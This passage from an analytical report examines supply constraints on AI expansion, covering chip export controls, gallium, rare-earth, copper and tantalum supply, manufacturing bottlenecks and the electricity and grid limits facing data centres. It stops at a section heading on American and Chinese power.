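The United States also controls a chokepoint in advanced chips. In October 2022 it barred sales to China of the most capable AI chips and much of the equipment for making them, then tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. The rules also cover many foreign products made with American technology, so the US government can restrict what factories in Taiwan and South Korea sell to China. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship an extreme-ultraviolet machine to China.

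Kumar and Kotasthane explain why control of advanced lithography should last longer than China's control of gallium. China dominates gallium because it is the cheapest producer, but others know how to make the metal, so a long period of high prices can end its dominance. Buyers of advanced lithography equipment cannot make it themselves at any price. The distinction is persuasive, though countries can also close gaps in capability, and a ban gives the excluded country a strong reason to do so.

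China has kept building AI under the controls. Akimitsu counts 79 leading models from Chinese organisations in 2025 and 68 from American ones, and finds that Chinese models accounted for about 66 per cent of use on one large routing service in July 2026. The number of models does not measure their quality, and a service that helps programmers switch between models probably attracts users of cheap ones. Still, the figures show that losing access to the best chips did not shut China out of the field, though not how much further it would have got with them.

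Each country can now hurt the other, which gives both a reason for restraint. But restrictions on magnets take effect over weeks and restrictions on lithography over years, so the two do not fully offset each other. The United States could lose production before its chip controls had added much to China's difficulties. Withholding magnets, meanwhile, would do little to solve China's lack of lithography machines unless the United States agreed to lift the controls in exchange.

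### Whether the power wears out

In *Beyond asymmetry*, an essay first printed in 1978, Hirschman criticised his earlier theory for describing dependence without asking how countries escape it. A small country has more reason to pay attention to a trading relationship than a large partner for which the trade is minor, so it may work harder to end its dependence than the large country works to maintain it. If this argument holds for minerals, each use of a chokepoint would encourage buyers to build stocks, find other routes and finance new plants.

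Stockpiling gallium would cost very little, since a year's American consumption was worth about $11 million at 2025 import prices. Yet American consumers reported stocks of 3.4 tonnes at the end of 2025, which was about nine weeks of use and had hardly changed since 2023. Stockpiling is harder once controls exist, because China's export licences require a named end use, so buyers have to build a stockpile before a dispute, when the risk seems remote.

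New plants last longer but take more time to start producing. The most advanced gallium project outside China is at Alcoa's alumina refinery at Wagerup in Western Australia. Venna (2026), in *Alcoa to build gallium plant at Wagerup refinery*, reported that Alcoa and the governments of Australia, Japan and the United States made the final investment decision in July 2026. Builders broke ground in August, and Semiconductor Today's *Ground broken on Alcoa-Sojitz Gallium Recovery Project in Western Australia* says the plant could produce up to 10 per cent of the world's supply. That is 100 tonnes a year, more than five times what the United States uses.

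Wagerup shows that the gallium problem can be solved, and why companies left it unsolved. The American government alone is investing about $174 million, according to Semiconductor Today's *US Department of War investing $174m in Alcoa's alumina refinery*. That would pay for nearly 16 years of American gallium consumption at 2025 prices, so the investment makes sense only as insurance or to supply customers in several countries. China also has about 700 tonnes of idle annual capacity, seven times Wagerup's planned output, and could flood the market at any time. Kumar and Kotasthane recommend minimum prices and government shareholdings for this reason.

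Even with an existing refinery and the backing of three governments, the project took three years from China's first licences to the start of construction. Other projects are at an earlier stage. *Alcoa Chosen for Critical Minerals Project in Saline County* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report, describes a $162 million American programme of nine pilot plants, one of which is to extract gallium from the red mud left by old alumina production in Arkansas. The American military has also put $29.9 million into a demonstration plant in Louisiana, and companies have announced projects in Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea. The Payne Institute's *Strategic Intervention to Rebuild Semiconductor Minerals Capacity in the West* concludes that the G7 countries could recover large amounts of gallium and germanium relative to demand, but only with public support.

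Rare-earth production outside China is further along. Johnston estimates that in 2025 the United States made 8,900 tonnes of rare-earth compounds and metals, up from 800 in 2023, and exported 14,000 tonnes of ore and compounds, down from 37,500 in 2024. More of the ore from California's Mountain Pass mine now stays in the country for processing. But American ore contains mostly light rare earths, and the April 2025 licences cover mainly heavy ones. The Australian company Lynas began separating dysprosium in Malaysia in 2025, on a small scale compared with China.

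Imports covered 67 per cent of American use of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2025, up from 53 per cent in 2024, because demand grew faster than domestic output. Much of the extra tonnage was low-value material. The Deep Dive's *US Grew More Reliant on Mineral Imports in 2025, Reversing Two-Year Decline* (2026) reports that the country imported more than half of its supply of each of 54 minerals in 2025, up from 46 minerals the year before.

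The aftermath of the 2010 dispute suggests that a dominant supplier's power can return. High prices persuaded the American company Molycorp to reopen Mountain Pass, but prices fell and it went bankrupt in 2015. Japan kept paying for alternatives. It financed Lynas, and China's share of Japanese rare-earth imports fell from about 90 per cent to about 60. Most other buyers returned to the cheapest supplier, and in 2024 China still processed 90 per cent of the world's rare earths. Dependence can shrink, as Keohane and Nye argued, but it did so where a government kept paying for alternatives after the crisis had passed. Elsewhere, customers were nearly as exposed when China imposed controls in 2025 as they had been 15 years earlier.

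## Whether mineral supply can keep pace with chips and data centres

The amount of a metal that AI needs matters even when every supplier is willing to sell. A buyer who needs only a few tonnes can stockpile the metal, outbid other users or wait for one new plant such as Wagerup, but a buyer who needs a tenth of the world's output has fewer choices.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) has estimated how much extra material data centres of all kinds will need by 2030. Elliott and colleagues cite its figures:

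| Material | Extra demand by 2030 | Main uses in a data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | Up to 2% of 2024 demand | Power cables, cooling |
| Silicon | Up to 2% of 2024 demand | Chips |
| Rare earths | Over 3% of 2024 demand | Magnets in drives and cooling equipment |
| Gallium | Up to 11% of present supply | Chips, power electronics |

Most of the material in a data centre, by weight, goes into the building and its power supply, while the rarer materials go mainly into the electronics. Data-centre demand comes to 512,000 tonnes for copper but only about 100 tonnes for gallium. Allgood and Hulak estimate in *Metals at scale for AI at scale* that each megawatt of data-centre capacity contains 60 to 75 tonnes of minerals, mostly in power and cooling systems. Amoah, Brown and colleagues (2026) modelled 20 materials up to 2035 in *Mineral demand from AI data centers* and also found that bulk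 infrastructure accounts for most of the demand.

### How much copper a megawatt needs

Forecasters usually estimate data centres' demand for copper by multiplying new capacity by the tonnes of copper used per megawatt. The best-known figure, 27 tonnes per megawatt, comes from a single site that Microsoft opened in Chicago in 2009. According to Fastmarkets' *DeepSeek, data centers and copper demand*, industry observers estimated at the time that the site took 2,177 tonnes of copper. That equals 2,400 American short tons, the figure that the blogger warnajith (2010) repeated in *Inside Microsoft Chicago data center*.

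An intensity of 27 tonnes of copper per megawatt implies a capacity of about 80 megawatts. But Josefsberg, in *Microsoft Brings Two More Mega Data Centers Online in July*, gave the capacity as 60 megawatts of "critical power", the supply that runs the computing equipment. His figure is probably better because he managed Microsoft's infrastructure, and it raises the intensity to 36 tonnes. He also expected cooling and other overheads to add 22 per cent to the power draw, which makes the intensity about 30 tonnes per megawatt of total draw. Only half of the 60 megawatts belonged to the first phase, so if all the copper was used in that phase, the intensity was twice as high. Allgood and Hulak keep the 80 megawatts and get 26 tonnes per megawatt with nearby power connections included, but only about 12 for the facility alone.

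Newer estimates of copper use also vary. S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* (2026) uses 39 tonnes of copper per megawatt for a typical AI training centre, 47 for one in China, where operators often install two full sets of power equipment, and 21 for a cryptocurrency site, which needs no backup. Tom's Hardware's *Why copper markets are feeling the pinch* reports that other analysts estimate 25 to 30 tonnes for AI centres. S&P Global's figures are higher partly because they include backup equipment. Mining companies, including BHP, Rio Tinto and Freeport-McMoRan, paid for much of S&P Global's study and benefit when investors expect high demand, although Google also contributed.

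The table shows what building 100 gigawatts of new data centres over five years would require. World copper use is about 28 million tonnes a year.

| What the figure includes | Tonnes per megawatt | Total, million tonnes | Share of world yearly use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility alone | 12 | 1.2 | 0.9% |
| Chicago site, usual figure | 27 | 2.7 | 1.9% |
| AI training centre | 39 | 3.9 | 2.8% |
| AI training centre, grid and renewable power | 67 | 6.7 | 4.8% |

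The last row uses S&P Global's estimate that power lines and renewable plants for data centres will take 1.0 million tonnes of copper a year by 2040. S&P Global expects builders to add 36 gigawatts of capacity that year, so the extra copper comes to about 28 tonnes per megawatt.

The grid is the least certain part of estimates of how much copper data centres will need. S&P Global assigns data centres a share of all grid construction in proportion to their electricity use, but most of them connect directly to high-voltage transmission lines, which use more aluminium than copper. Tom's Hardware quotes an analyst at the consultancy Wood Mackenzie who expects about 0.7 million tonnes of copper to go into data centres themselves by 2030 and as much as 5 million into new grid equipment. Another consultancy, CRU, attributes only about 1.1 million tonnes of grid copper directly to data centres. Adding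 the 0.7 million tonnes to each grid figure gives a total of up to 5.7 million tonnes using Wood Mackenzie's estimate or about 1.8 million using CRU's, which is roughly 4 or 1.3 per cent of world copper use over five years.

Meeting even the highest of these totals, the 6.7 million tonnes in the table's last row, would use only 0.7 per cent of world copper reserves. *Copper*, a USGS data sheet (Flanagan, 2026), puts reserves at 980 million tonnes and identified resources at 1.5 billion.

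### What data centres do to the copper price

Even a small share of demand can raise the price when supply is tight. The International Copper Study Group, an association of governments, forecast a global shortfall of about 150,000 tonnes of refined copper in 2026. At 27 tonnes per megawatt, building 100 gigawatts of data centres over five years would take 540,000 tonnes a year, more than three times that shortfall. Copper reached a record $14,500 a tonne in January 2026, according to Rabobank's *Supply chain constraints are curbing US data center development* (2026).

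Data-centre companies can afford such prices. S&P Global estimates that data centres and their power supply used 1.1 million tonnes of copper in 2025. At the average price for the first half of 2026, that much copper costs about $14 billion. Rabobank cites an estimate of $770 billion for global capital spending on data centres, so doubling the price of copper would add about 2 per cent to that spending.

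S&P Global expects data-centre demand for copper to reach 1.8 million tonnes in 2030, stay there until 2035 and rise to 2.5 million in 2040. Demand levels off because it depends on how much capacity companies add each year, rather than on how much they already have. If demand grew by 25 per cent a year instead, it would reach 3.4 million tonnes in 2030, or 12 per cent of present world use, and about 10 million in 2035, or 37 per cent. Copper would become a serious constraint, but only after a decade of such growth.

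Robots could bring that point closer. S&P Global calculates that a billion humanoid robots by 2040, each containing 8 kilograms of copper, would require 1.6 million tonnes of copper a year. Ten billion would require 16.5 million tonnes, more than half of what the world uses now. The industrial explosion that Davidson and Hadshar describe would therefore strain copper supply far more than data centres alone would.

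Engineers are also reducing the copper needed per megawatt. A higher voltage delivers the same power with less current, so the cables can be thinner. The Reuters columnist Home reported in *AI may not be the demand booster copper bulls expect* (June 2026) that Nvidia's proposed 800-volt system would let the same wire carry 157 per cent more power. That would cut the copper in those cables by about 60 per cent for a given load. S&P Global expects optical fibre to save another 4 or 5 tonnes of copper per megawatt by replacing the cables that link racks.

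Construction may also be slower than the announcements suggest. Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026) warns that copper markets are responding to announced projects, some of which may open years late or never. Forecasters have also underestimated demand. Copper Development Association's *Copper in Data Centers* (2023), which drew on interviews from before the AI boom, expected data centres' yearly copper use in North America to grow by only about half between 2020 and 2040. By S&P Global's figures, their worldwide use nearly quadrupled between 2020 and 2025.

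### Gallium and rare earths

Gallium is the only material on the IEA's list for which data centres could increase demand by more than a tenth. Schnebele estimates that producers made 900 tonnes in 2025 and could have made 1,700. The idle plants could supply eight times the extra 100 tonnes that data centres might need, but nearly all of them are in China. The output planned at Wagerup, in Western Australia, would also be just enough to meet that extra demand.

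Gallium will also have new customers outside AI. S&P Global's *Gallium Market Report* (2026) puts total demand at about 1,000 tonnes in 2025 and projects about 1,740 tonnes in 2030, slightly more than all existing plants could produce. Part of this demand comes from magnets for electric motors and wind turbines. A shortage in 2030 is therefore plausible even if AI's needs stay small.

SMM's *High-Purity Gallium Prices Surge in Europe* reported a price of $2,350 a kilogram in June 2026. That is four times the average American import price in 2025, although some of the difference may reflect purity. Even at $2,350, the extra 100 tonnes would cost $235 million, or 0.03 per cent of what companies spend on data centres. AI companies could easily pay this, so the danger is that no one outside China has gallium to sell.

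For rare earths, new mines alone will not be enough. According to the IEA, announced mining projects outside the leading producer could supply nearly 50,000 tonnes by 2035. Planned refineries could separate less than 40,000 tonnes of that, and plants for metals, alloys and magnets could handle only about 18,000. Data-centre operators need finished magnets, so the smallest figure is the relevant one. The IEA's list of the materials most exposed to supply risk includes gallium, magnet rare earths and germanium, but not copper or tantalum.

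### Tantalum

According to Friedline, the world mined about 2,500 tonnes of tantalum in 2025, including 1,300 tonnes in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. There is no public parts list for AI servers, so any estimate of AI's share of tantalum demand has to rest on assumptions.

An H100 draws 700 watts. Doubling that to allow for the rest of the server and the cooling gives 1.4 kilowatts of data-centre capacity per AI processor, so a hundred gigawatts would run about 71 million processors. If each comes with 2 kilograms of circuit board containing 1.44 grams of tantalum per kilogram, the figure Elliott and colleagues report for server mainboards, together they would need about 205 tonnes of tantalum. Over five years that is 41 tonnes a year, or 1.6 per cent of mine output. To take 10 per cent, each processor would need more than 17 grams, six times the assumed amount.

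The official statistics are too rough to confirm such an estimate. In the 2025 edition of the USGS data sheet, Friedline put American tantalum consumption in 2024 at 770 tonnes. The 2026 edition gives 566 tonnes for the same year, and the 204-tonne revision is five times the estimated yearly demand from AI. The 2025 edition does, however, attribute the growth in American imports mainly to a recovery in demand from consumer electronics and data centres.

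Tantalum ore averaged $180 per kilogram of tantalum oxide in 2025, or about $220 per kilogram of the tantalum it contains. Prices jumped early in 2026, and IMARC Group's *US Tantalum Prices Hold at USD 502/KG Amid Stable Industrial Demand* suggests they were still high in the middle of the year, although its figure of $502 per kilogram is probably for refined metal, which costs more than ore. At that price, the tantalum for one AI processor would cost about $1.45 on the assumptions above.

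A tantalum shortage would affect capacitor makers before chip buyers, but capacitor makers could switch to the aluminium-polymer and ceramic types that Philip Lessner described. Mines outside the Congo would still produce about 29 times the estimated AI demand if Congolese supply stopped, although AI companies would have to outbid makers of jet-engine alloys for the metal. Capacitor makers buy tantalum powder rather than ore, so a loss of powder plants could hurt them even if mining continued. China supplied 47 per cent of American imports of tantalum metal and powder between 2021 and 2024.

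### Why new mines are slow and what is faster

Home puts the construction time of a data centre at 18 to 24 months. Rabobank says a new copper mine can take up to 17 years to reach production. Geologists first drill for years to learn the size and grade of a deposit. Engineers then test how to separate the metal, and the company applies for permits covering land, water and waste, which local opponents can challenge in court. Lenders usually wait for the test results and permits before they commit billions of dollars. The company then builds the roads, power lines, pit and mill. Most of these steps have to happen in order, so extra money shortens the total time only a little.

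Investors also worry about what happens after a mine opens. One of the industry's difficulties listed by S&P Global is the "obsolescing bargain", in which a government demands better terms once a company has spent its money on a mine it cannot move. Price slumps deter investors too. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that investment in critical minerals fell by 9 per cent in 2025. Lithium specialists cut their investment by about 40 per cent, while copper companies raised theirs by 8 per cent.

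Based on the projects announced so far, the IEA expects copper supply in 2035 to be 25 per cent below requirements, compared with 30 per cent in its previous outlook. This gap will probably keep copper expensive, though high prices would reduce the shortfall by bringing in more scrap and leading some users to switch to aluminium. The trade journalist Langford reports that, according to the IEA, the outlook for the next few years has "worsened considerably", partly because of a chemical shortage.

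Several sources of supply can respond sooner than new mines:

- **Scrap.** Almost a fifth of the world's refined copper already comes from scrap, and a new American smelter and refinery for it opened in 2025. But American recovery from discarded products grew by only about 20,000 tonnes that year, enough for 0.7 gigawatts at 27 tonnes per megawatt.
- **Stocks.** American stocks of refined copper rose from 123,000 to 450,000 tonnes during 2025, while buyers were uncertain about import tariffs. The increase alone would be enough for 12 gigawatts.
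- **Mine waste.** Lux Research's *Rare Earth Supply and Data Center Growth* suggests that tailings, the ground-up rock left over from earlier mining, and other new sources could supply the small amounts of rare earths that data centres need.
- **Idle plants.** Owners can restart a closed mine or refinery that still has its permits and equipment much faster than they can build one, provided they expect high prices to last.

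The fastest response is to take metal from other users. Fox Business' *Amazon digs deep for AI gold* describes a deal for Amazon to receive about 14,000 tonnes of copper over four years. That would be enough for roughly 500 megawatts of data-centre capacity, a small part of what Amazon is building, but it shows that a technology company worried about supply can buy directly from a mining project. Such deals don't increase the total supply unless they help finance new production, so they mainly shift the shortage to other buyers.

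### Processors, packaging and memory

The longest waits in 2026 have been for manufactured parts. In May, Rabobank reported lead times of 36 to 52 weeks for graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, and up to 52 weeks for networking equipment. The wait for printed circuit boards had grown from 8–12 weeks to 20–30, and hard drives had reportedly sold out through 2027. Rabobank attributes the delays for networking equipment and circuit boards to demand that has outgrown production capacity.

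Advanced packaging, most of which TSMC does, is a similar case, because an AI company cannot use a finished processor until it is joined to its memory. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook* lists shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment among the limits on data-centre growth, Asianet Newsable reported in November 2026.

The memory shortage has spread from AI to phones and PCs. Android Authority reported in December 2026 that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of available memory capacity, according to the market researcher IDC. IDC expected the average smartphone to cost about 29 per cent more in 2026, and shipments of phones and of PCs each to fall by about 14 per cent. Memory makers produce chips for phones and for AI in the same kinds of plant, and a new plant takes years to build. AI companies secured their supply with large advance orders, so phone buyers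 paid more. A shortage of a metal would probably raise prices for other buyers in the same way.

Copper has also become much more expensive, but companies can still buy it at the market price, while some processor buyers have to wait a year. Rabobank treats copper as a bottleneck, but it cites high prices and forecast shortfalls, not data centres that stopped for lack of copper. Manufacturing therefore currently limits the growth of computing more than mining does.

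### The dispute over the main bottleneck

Rabobank argues that a mineral shortage would delay everything further along the supply chain, because every server, cable and cooling system needs metal. It cites a BloombergNEF forecast that copper supply could be 6 million tonnes short of demand by 2035. In *AI's Hidden Mineral Crisis*, Amoah, Brown and colleagues (2026) also expect problems, but in power infrastructure, electrical equipment and processing capacity rather than in AI chips.

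Lux Research, by contrast, expects local opposition and slow grid connections to cause more delays than minerals will. It assumed that the world would build 120 gigawatts of new data centres by 2030 and found that, for nearly every material, the amount required would be 10 per cent or less of annual world production. Van de Graaf (2025) writes in *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* that the supply of electricity and chips will determine how fast AI advances. Home also doubts that copper will run short, but considers shortages of gallium and germanium more likely because technology companies must compete for them with the Pentagon and a planned European stockpile.

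Much of this disagreement is about what to include. Lux Research studied only computing hardware, not the power equipment that worries Amoah and colleagues. Large transformers, for example, took only weeks to obtain before 2020. Buyers now wait years, which Allgood and Hulak attribute partly to limited output of the special steel used in transformer cores. That steel is mostly iron with a little silicon, and neither is scarce, so mining more iron would not relieve the shortage.

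The forecasts also cover different periods. Lux Research looks five years ahead, whereas the large copper shortfalls in other forecasts arrive in 2035 or 2040. Memory and packaging companies can build new plants within a few years, so the present shortages may ease before the end of the decade. A copper mine that takes 17 years to find and build would not open until 2043, even if the search began today. If demand keeps growing that long, metals could become a tighter constraint than chips, because chip factories can expand faster than many mines can.

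## Whether energy supply can keep pace with data centres

A data centre's owner can buy a year's supply of gallium in advance but can store at most a few hours' worth of electricity. The power must also reach the site, so a surplus elsewhere is useless without lines to carry it.

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025, 17 per cent more than the year before, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Use in centres built mainly for AI rose by 50 per cent. The agency's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 projects that all data centres will use about 1,000 TWh in 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Asianet Newsable reports that AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase. If their use also triples by 2030, as the IEA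 expected earlier in 2026, these figures imply that they used about 190 TWh in 2025.

| | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-focused data centres | about 190 TWh | about 580 TWh |
| All data centres | 485 TWh | about 1,000 TWh |
| World electricity use | 28,600 TWh | 33,600 TWh |
| Data centres' share | 1.7% | 3.0% |

The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* gives the figure for world electricity demand in 2025. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*, which reports an earlier IEA forecast, gives the figure for 2030. On these figures, factories, air conditioners, electric cars and other uses account for about nine tenths of the growth in demand between those years.

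Individual sites, however, are very large. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, with 946 megawatts of computing equipment. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that 93 large "AI factories" have a projected combined capacity of around 50 gigawatts, roughly Britain's peak demand. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the largest training run would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. Three months at 16 gigawatts would use 35 TWh, only 0.1 per cent of the world's electricity in 2030, but the developer would have to bring all of it to one campus or a few linked ones.

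### Plenty of fuel, too few connections

The table shows roughly what it would take to supply the whole increase in data-centre use, about 515 TWh a year, from a single source.

| Source | Amount needed | Compared with present supply |
|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | 100 billion cubic metres a year | 2.5% of world use |
| Coal | 200 million tonnes a year | Just over 2% of world use |
| Uranium | 13,000 tonnes a year | About a fifth of mine output |
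| Sunlight | 290 gigawatts of panels | Less than a year's growth in solar output |

The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that solar output will rise by more than 600 TWh a year, so solar plants alone should add more electricity in one year than data centres will add to demand in five. Uranium supply is the tightest of the four, but reactors take so long to build that mines would have time to expand. Gas became scarcer and more expensive in 2026 because the closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut off access to supplies, not because reserves had been depleted.

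The extra power will come from a mixture of fossil and low-carbon sources. The IEA forecasts that CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70 per cent by 2030 (Kitson, 2026). If their electricity use doubles over the same period, emissions per kilowatt-hour will fall by only about 15 per cent, which implies that gas and coal will supply a good part of the growth.

The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* lists gas turbines, transformers, chips and slow approvals, but not fuel, among the things holding back new data centres. Before a large site can join the grid, the grid operator has to check that lines and substations can carry the load even if one of them fails, and decide who pays for any upgrade. The utility then orders the equipment. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are waiting to connect worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow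 strongly to 2030*, though that total includes power plants and batteries as well as data centres. The agency thinks up to 1,600 gigawatts could connect fairly soon if grid operators used existing lines more fully and allowed more flexible connections.

Nobody knows how many of the proposed data centres will be built. Crosier, Onghai and Sircar (2026), in *AI for AI*, cite plans for roughly 100 gigawatts of data centres in Texas, where the grid's record peak demand from all customers is 91 gigawatts. Developers will not build all of them, but if grid planners expect too few, some data centres will go without power, and if they expect too many, other customers will pay for unused lines.

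Gas turbines are the clearest example of expansion lag. The United States has plenty of gas, but Crosier and colleagues put the wait for a new turbine at five to seven years. Worldwide orders rose by 70 per cent in 2025. Lightwave's *AI drives data center power investment surge says International Energy Agency* attributes the shortage to the small number of foundries that can make the heat-resistant alloys, coatings and single-crystal blades for the hottest parts.

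High prices have brought in little new supply so far. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 American states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions in which power companies promise to have plants available in a future year. PJM's demand forecast for 2028–29 rose by about 2 gigawatts, largely because of data centres, but the July 2026 auction attracted only about 0.5 gigawatts of new supply.

Crosier and colleagues give two reasons for this. Building is slow and risky, and a new plant can lower the price that its owner's other plants receive. Suppose a company owns 10 gigawatts and sells power at $60 a megawatt-hour. If another gigawatt pushed the price down to $54, the company would earn less from 11 gigawatts than it did from 10. A company with no existing plants would still gain by building, so this second problem is serious only where a few companies own most of the capacity.

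In the model of Texas, the average wholesale price doubles from $30 to $60 over ten years if nobody builds anything. That estimate is probably too low, because the model assumes that at $60 ordinary customers would give up three quarters of the power they'd otherwise use. Few households would, so the price would have to go higher before demand fell enough.

### What electricity costs an AI company

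Figures in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) imply that a data centre with a million H100 chips would draw about a gigawatt and use 8.8 TWh a year. A machine with eight of these chips draws 7.3 kilowatts on average during training, which is about 0.9 kilowatts per chip, or 1 kilowatt with cooling and other overheads.

Electricity for a million H100s would cost about $530 million a year at 6 cents a kilowatt-hour, a low American industrial price. Renting the chips at the market price of $2.40 an hour each would cost $21 billion a year. Electricity is about 2.5 per cent of that total, so doubling its price would raise the total by about 2.5 per cent. Its share of the owner's costs is a little higher, because the rental price includes the owner's profit.

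AI companies can therefore outbid other customers for power, as they can for minor metals, but their competitors for power include households. Newkirk and colleagues cite a study for the Virginia legislature which found that data centres could add $37 a month to a typical household's bill. PJM's market monitor attributed 40 per cent of the costs in its December 2025 auction to data centres due to open in 2027 and 2028. After bills rose by 20 per cent in parts of New Jersey, both candidates for governor made electricity prices central to their campaigns. Local opposition can stop a data centre even when the company building it is willing to pay high power prices.

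### Ways round the grid

Developers who don't want to wait can generate their own power. Newkirk and colleagues estimated the cost of doing so in different parts of the United States. The last column applies their prices to the example above and gives how much the total cost would rise if the price of power doubled.

| Supply | Cents per kilowatt-hour | Electricity's share of total cost |
|---|---|---|
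| Grid, Houston | 5.5 | 2% |
| Grid, south-eastern California | 18.5 | 7% |
| Large on-site gas plant, Colorado | roughly 10–15 | 4–6% |
| Small on-site gas plant, Colorado | 25–30 | 10–11% |
| Solar and batteries, West Texas | 27 | 10% |
| Solar and batteries, foggy northern California | 61 | 21% |

The price of solar power with batteries depends less on total sunshine than on the worst few days of cloud, because the batteries have to power the site through them. In a comparison by Newkirk and colleagues, power at a site in Colorado costs a third as much as at the foggy Californian site, though the two get about the same sunlight over a year.

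On-site gas works in any weather, but it needs spare turbines to cover breakdowns and sudden changes in load. The IEA calculates that a developer must install 30 to 70 per cent more capacity than the data centre needs. Since turbines are scarce, the agency doubts that on-site gas is always faster than a grid connection. Satellite images show land clearing or construction at only about a fifth of the American projects. The IEA still expects on-site gas to power 15 to 27 gigawatts of data centres by 2030. The total increase in data-centre electricity use averages about 59 gigawatts, so on-site gas could supply a quarter of it or somewhat more.

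Batteries are useful even at a site with a grid connection. Thousands of chips in a training run start and stop together, so the load can swing by more than half of the site's rated capacity within a second. Batteries smooth these swings. The IEA thinks data centres could have 20 to 25 gigawatts of them by 2030.

A data centre can also agree to cut its use when the grid is short of power, in return for an earlier connection. An idle chip loses about $2.40 an hour in rent and saves only 6 cents of electricity, but grids are under strain for only a few hours a year. A chip that stops for 1 per cent of the time, or 88 hours, loses about $210 a year. If the agreement lets the site open a year sooner, the same chip earns an extra $21,000, about 100 times that annual loss. This is probably the cheapest of the options, although it only works where the grid has spare capacity most of the time.

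Some companies have turned to old nuclear plants. Constellation Energy announced in 2024 that it would spend $1.6 billion to restart an 835-megawatt reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and Microsoft agreed to buy the power for 20 years. That is about $1,900 per kilowatt, roughly an eighth of what the newest American reactors cost to build. But only a few such reactors are available to restart. Small modular reactors, which manufacturers would build largely in factories, could supply power in later years. Agreements linked to them grew from 25 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 45 gigawatts, according to w.media's *Data center power demand will double by 2030*. Newkirk and colleagues cite earlier work that found these reactors unlikely to be ready in time for near-term demand.

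### What a year's delay is worth

Power from a site's own panels costs several times as much as power from a cheap grid, so whether to pay for it depends on the value of opening early. Newkirk and colleagues modelled a training centre with 100,000 H100s at 4,317 locations across the continental United States. For each location, they used hourly weather data to estimate cooling needs and solar output, then compared a grid connection with on-site gas and two solar systems with batteries, one using alternating current and the other direct current. The off-grid systems had to meet the full load in at least 99 per cent of hours.

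They then added the value of computing lost before opening to the ordinary cost of power:

adjusted cost per kilowatt-hour = (building and running costs + lost computing) / electricity delivered,

where lost computing is the number of chips times the hours of waiting times $2.40. They discounted all future amounts at 7 per cent a year. They assumed that a solar system takes two years to build, a gas plant about four, and a grid connection between two and a half and five, depending on the region.

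The grid was generally cheapest without the charge for delay, but adding the charge made direct-current solar cheapest in 85 per cent of locations and the grid in the other 15 per cent. If developers could get a gas plant running in three years, solar was still cheapest in about 55 per cent of locations, gas in 35 per cent and the grid in 9 per cent. Using direct current throughout cut the cost of solar power by 18 per cent on average, because it avoids equipment that converts between direct and alternating current.

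The size of the delay charge explains these results. A site with 100,000 chips loses about $2.1 billion of computing for each year its opening is delayed. If it draws 100 megawatts on average, solar power at 27 cents per kilowatt-hour costs $184 million a year more than grid power at 6 cents. Over 25 years, discounted at 7 per cent, this extra cost comes to about $2.1 billion, roughly the same as the loss from opening one year late.

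The study probably overstates the loss from delay. It counts the full rent on 100,000 chips from the start of construction, but a company that expects to wait for the grid would buy its chips later or use them somewhere else, and so lose only the profit on them. At the median location, the grid is a better choice than solar once a chip-hour is worth less than $1.61, and the profit could easily be below that. However, the study also leaves out the cost of new lines and substations, which makes the grid look too cheap, and a company racing to train a leading model may value its chips at far more than the market rent.

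Solar power also needs a lot of land. Newkirk and colleagues allow 4.17 acres per megawatt of panels, so a site drawing 100 megawatts on average needs at least 1,700 acres even in a sunny place, and more to get through cloudy weeks. A gigawatt site needs ten times that. They assume that developers can get the land without delay, which seems optimistic at this scale. They also warn that a trade dispute over solar panels or battery materials would slow construction. China dominates the production of both, so a developer who uses solar panels and batteries to avoid an American grid queue depends more on Chinese exports.

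### Whether the grid will stop the growth or slow it

Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that training runs about 10,000 times the size of OpenAI's GPT-4 run would probably be feasible by 2030, with power and chip production among the tightest limits. It estimated that a developer could get 1 to 5 gigawatts at a single campus, or 2 to 45 gigawatts by training one model across many campuses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is less definite, describing both continued progress at the current rate to 2030 and a slowdown caused by shortages of data or energy as plausible.

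Others expect the grid to fall short much sooner. Calvin Butler, chief executive of the American utility Exelon, warned that regions short of capacity could face rolling blackouts as soon as 2027. Morales, summarising the IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, calls power grids, rather than AI chips, the real bottleneck.

The IEA's forecast falls between these positions. The agency says bottlenecks have made the most aggressive growth less likely in the next few years, but investment to remove them could allow faster growth after 2030. If AI centres' electricity use triples in five years, it grows by about 25 per cent a year. If chips also do 40 per cent more computing per unit of energy each year, which is close to their recent rate of improvement, total computing grows by about 75 per cent a year, or 16-fold by 2030. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has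 recently grown about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, total computing would grow nearly 100-fold by 2030. So if the IEA is right about electricity, the growth of computing has to slow considerably unless chips' efficiency improves much faster than it has recently.

Better software could make up some of the difference. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. But people keep finding harder tasks for AI, and some use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

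The blackout warning is plausible for a few regions, but it doesn't support the idea that growth will stop everywhere. A developer who cannot connect to the grid in Virginia can try another state or country, buy turbines at a high price or build a solar plant. Each option adds cost or a year or two of delay, and AI companies have shown that they will pay the extra cost.

### American and Chinese power

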